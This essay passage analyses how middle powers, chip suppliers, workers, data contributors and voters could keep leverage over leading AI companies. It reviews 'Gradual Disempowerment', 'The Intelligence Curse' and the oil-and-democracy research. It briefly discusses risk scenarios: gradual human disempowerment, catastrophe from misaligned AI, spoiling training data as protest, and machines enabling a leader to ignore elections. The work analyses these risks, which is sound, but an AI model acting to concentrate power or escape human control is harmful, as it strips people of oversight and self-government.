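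How long suppliers have to use their leverage depends partly on how fast AI progresses. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses four scenarios instead of a single prediction. Segal reports that many lab leaders expect current methods to keep producing better models, in which case AI could surpass humans in every field within three to five years. Replacing ASML or most of TSMC would probably take longer, so suppliers would still have leverage when restraint matters most, but they would have very little time to agree on how to use it. If progress is slower, suppliers will have more time to organize, but the leading countries and companies will also have more time to build substitutes.

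### How supplying AI differs from maintaining a canal

A man hired to replace an absent member of the Thulo Kulo earned a day's wage but got no say over the water. Most suppliers to AI leaders are more like him than like the downstream irrigators, because they sell something for money and the buyer owes them nothing more.

A supplier with enough leverage to win restraint from a leader often has little reason to ask for it instead of money. Suppose that six countries each value a leader's delay of a risky model at 10, and that the leader would lose 50 by delaying. One of the six makes an input that the leader would give up 50 to get. That country gains 10 by asking for the delay and 50 by asking for cash, so it will take the cash, even though the six countries together value the delay at 60.

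The other five could change its mind by paying it at least 8 each, for a total of 40. Each would then gain up to 2 overall, but would gain more if the others paid instead. Tail-enders don't have this free-rider problem when they bargain for water, because the water goes to their own fields. The problem is a good reason for middle powers to coordinate even where one supplier could stop the leaders by itself.

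Some sellers attach conditions to how buyers use their goods. American export controls restrict what foreign buyers may do with advanced chips, and China's suspended October rules would have given it a say in some military AI. But so far, large states have mostly used such conditions against rivals, and middle powers have used them at a leader's request.

An AI company that loses its supply of memory for a year may fall behind its rivals for good, so a supplier can demand more from it than from a company without rivals. But a company with rivals also risks more by agreeing to restraint. An irrigator at the head of a canal who lets water past loses some of his crop but keeps his place on the canal, while an AI company that delays a model may lose first place to a competitor that made no promises. Suppliers would probably have to demand the same restraint from all the leaders, but the United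 States and China do not buy from all the same suppliers.

Suppliers are also not always followers. China has used its rare earths to pursue its own position in AI, and has no obvious reason to ask for terms that would help Kenya or Belgium. Nvidia is American and would lose sales if AI companies slowed down. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes the Chinese market as massively lucrative for the company. So Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor wider access to chips, which many followers want, but none to favor restraint.

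Followers can also reduce their need for leaders, much as a tail-ender can by digging a well. They can download open-weight models, which anyone may run on their own computers, or train a model to copy the answers of a better one. A country with a decent open model loses less if a leader cuts off access, so it can refuse a bad deal and bargain harder over price. But it still needs chips to run the model, and somebody has to keep releasing new models.

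A well can protect a farmer from an upstream neighbor who takes too much water, because the farmer only needed the water. But a country that runs its own open models is still exposed to an AI leader's mistakes. If a leader releases a system that helps criminals break into hospitals, that country's hospitals are at risk too.

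## What workers, data contributors and citizens supply to AI leaders

When a concrete weir removes the need for downstream irrigators' maintenance labor, upstream irrigators lose a reason to share water with them. Governments and companies similarly need ordinary people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and AI could eventually replace them in many of these roles.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

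1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
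5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

The second step resembles Ostrom and Gardner's argument, except that no threat is needed. For example, a government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed the people's money, work and military service. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

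Competition drives the third step. A company that requires a person to approve every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers may be weaker than one that uses machines. Companies and countries might dislike where this leads but be unable to stop on their own.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the remedy were to tax AI companies and give everyone the money, people would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Today, a family that loses its benefits can look for work. If there were no work, the family would have no labor to withhold and no other source of support.

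### What oil did to democracy

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a country that gets its revenue from AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Such a state has little financial reason to pay for schools, because educated citizens don't produce more oil. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse, because oil runs out and rulers who depend on it still need people to staff the army and the bureaucracy.

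They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of federal revenue in fiscal 2024. Some of that came from taxes on investment income, but most federal revenue still comes from taxes on what people earn by working.

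Oil states don't all neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The paper *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments stop caring about citizens, describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the Omani figures.

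Eibl and Hertog attribute welfare spending in autocracies like Oman to credible threats of revolt. If they are right, people there had leverage even though the oil industry hardly needed their work. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

Researchers disagree about whether oil generally makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and estimates that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale. Exports of other minerals also went with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the leverage argument, because farming needs many workers and an oil field needs few. But farm exports also bring governments less money directly,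 which could explain the difference just as well.

Ross also found that governments that got more of their revenue from taxes were more democratic. Accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so taxation may explain part of the effect but probably not most of it. His measure includes taxes on company profits, so it doesn't isolate how much a government depends on its citizens.

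A country may be both oil-rich and undemocratic because of its history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to account for this by comparing each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no evidence that oil blocks democracy. Ross also reports, in a footnote to his article, that the effect of oil was not statistically significant when he used a similar method.

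Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data. They agree that oil did little harm before the 1970s, but find that it has strongly held back democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profit until governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on it in the 1970s. After 1980, countries with little oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil-rich countries.

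Researchers still disagree about how oil affects democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and considers the evidence robust that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

Oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. It is much less clear that a new source of income would end democracy in a rich country. In Ross's 2001 model, an oil find worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

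Taxing AI could also carry a risk that Andersen and Ross found with oil, which became harmful when governments, instead of foreign companies, collected the profits. AI revenue now goes mainly to companies, so a government that taxed it heavily to support its people would become more like a rentier state. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with Congo in *The Intelligence Curse*, but Simon Lermen objects in a comment that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference.

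AI also differs from oil because a competitor can build another model but can't copy an oil field. If several companies sell similar systems, competition may push prices down until there is little profit to fund a government. AI would then be cheap for people with money, but those who had lost their wages might have little to spend.

### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts the last step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He argues that if AI does all the work, income will go to the people who own companies, land and computers. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that everyone losing control even after engineers solve the technical problem of aligning AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power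 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Somebody who owns no shares has little leverage in either case. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Property protects people only while somebody enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a shareholder who loses his shares and can't work has no wages to fall back on.

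In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that people in these scenarios hardly react. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out strikes, political movements and other reactions that could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

Workers who expect to be replaced have more leverage if they strike early, while their employers still need them. But an early strike may also give employers a reason to automate faster, much as China's controls on rare earths led American buyers to look for other suppliers.

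### Can AI replace the labs' own staff?

The workers AI companies need most are their own researchers and engineers, who have won concessions before. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested and some resigned, the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days.

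AI can now write code for these employees, but that is only part of a researcher's job. If a model wrote 90% of a lab's code, the engineers would not necessarily lose 90% of their leverage. Head-enders badly need the last few days of labor on a canal that carries no water until all the work is done. If the model couldn't reliably choose what to build or notice wrong results, a walkout by the people who do those things could still seriously set back the lab.

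The share of code written by AI can also be misleading. If AI writes 90% of a lab's code but the total per engineer has grown tenfold, the engineers still write as much themselves as they did before.

A lab's spending on AI for its researchers is also hard to interpret. Suppose each researcher uses $2,000 of AI a day, or $500,000 over 250 working days. A company would be unlikely to spend that much to help people it didn't need. But if the AI later became able to do the rest of their job, the same budget could pay for AI to replace them.

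The best measure of researchers' leverage would be how much a lab's progress would slow if half of them left. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor the size of the AI budget measures that. Leverage could rise for a while as the remaining human work becomes concentrated in fewer people. A smaller group could more easily organize a strike, but it would also be cheaper for the lab to buy off.

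### How much the whole economy needs workers

The share of an economy's income that workers earn is a rough measure of how much the economy needs them. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of all income, down from a peak around 1970.

Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of the American economy at around 60% for over a century. Their figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so comparing it with the share paid to employees doesn't show that labor's share has dropped by ten points. The employee share was falling long before chatbots, and it can fall when profits grow quickly, even if companies need as many workers as before.

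Employers presumably pay current wages because they still need workers, and a general strike would do enormous damage. But most workers have little direct leverage over AI companies. A nurses' strike, for example, would hurt patients long before it hurt OpenAI. Electricians who wire data centers have more leverage, but mostly until the building is finished.

### Can people withhold their data?

People also supply AI companies with text, pictures, code and conversations. *Data Leverage* (Vincent and colleagues, 2020) describes how people could use their data to influence technology companies. They can go on a data strike by leaving a service or using privacy tools, spoil the data with misleading entries, or give it to a competitor.

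A data strike is weaker than a labor strike because companies can store data. A tail-ender who stays home this spring leaves this spring's work undone, but a novelist who deletes her website can't remove its text from a model already trained on it. Vincent and colleagues note that a data strike's effect depends on how well regulations can force companies to delete or regularly retrain their models.

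A data strike also needs many participants. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to *D*^−0.1, where *D* is the amount of training data (the exponent is only illustrative). If a tenth of contributors withdraw their data, the error rate rises by about 1%. If half do, it rises by about 7%. A small group has more leverage if it holds data that nobody else has, such as records of a rare disease.

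Synthetic data, which AI models produce themselves, can replace some human contributions. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate if they train repeatedly on their own output. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human data in the mix prevents this. Companies already have that data, which weakens the leverage contributors get from the risk of deterioration.

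Companies need data about new events, and they pay for some of it. The money often goes to whoever controls access. In June 2023, thousands of Reddit forums shut temporarily to protest fees for access to the site's data. Reddit kept the fees and warned the forums' volunteer moderators that it could replace them. In 2024 it licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year.

Authors have done better in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use. If other courts agree, a company can train on a book without the author's permission by buying a copy for about $20.

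### Votes and building permits

Citizens can keep some leverage even if nobody needs their work or data. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, argues that the relevant remedies for much disempowerment will be political, because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and politicians can't legally replace human voters with machines.

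But a vote for a candidate covers every issue at once. Politicians can ignore what people want from AI companies if most voters care more about prices or immigration.

A law can restrain every American AI company at once, so no company has to act alone and fall behind its domestic rivals. Voters also aren't tempted, as suppliers are, to take cash instead of asking for restraint, although the industry can offer jobs and tax revenue to districts that welcome it.

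Local governments have leverage because data centers need land and permits, but that leverage is weak when a developer can easily go elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data center. The developer pursued the project under county rules instead, with a cooling system that would use much less water. The residents who objected to the water use won a concession but did not stop the project. A statewide rule would be harder to avoid, though a developer could still choose another state.

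Votes may not protect people forever. Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while politicians let AI draft and enforce more and more of the laws. An election binds a government only if officials, judges and soldiers will enforce the result. If machines that obey the president replaced those people, a president who lost could ignore the result. Keeping people in these jobs could therefore preserve citizens' leverage, even if machines did the work better.

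Citizens can strengthen their position by securing rights while companies and governments still need them, just as farmers at the tail end of a canal can secure a right to water before concrete lining reduces the need for their maintenance labor. But a law that only Americans can vote on may do little for a Kenyan who loses a job to an American company's AI.
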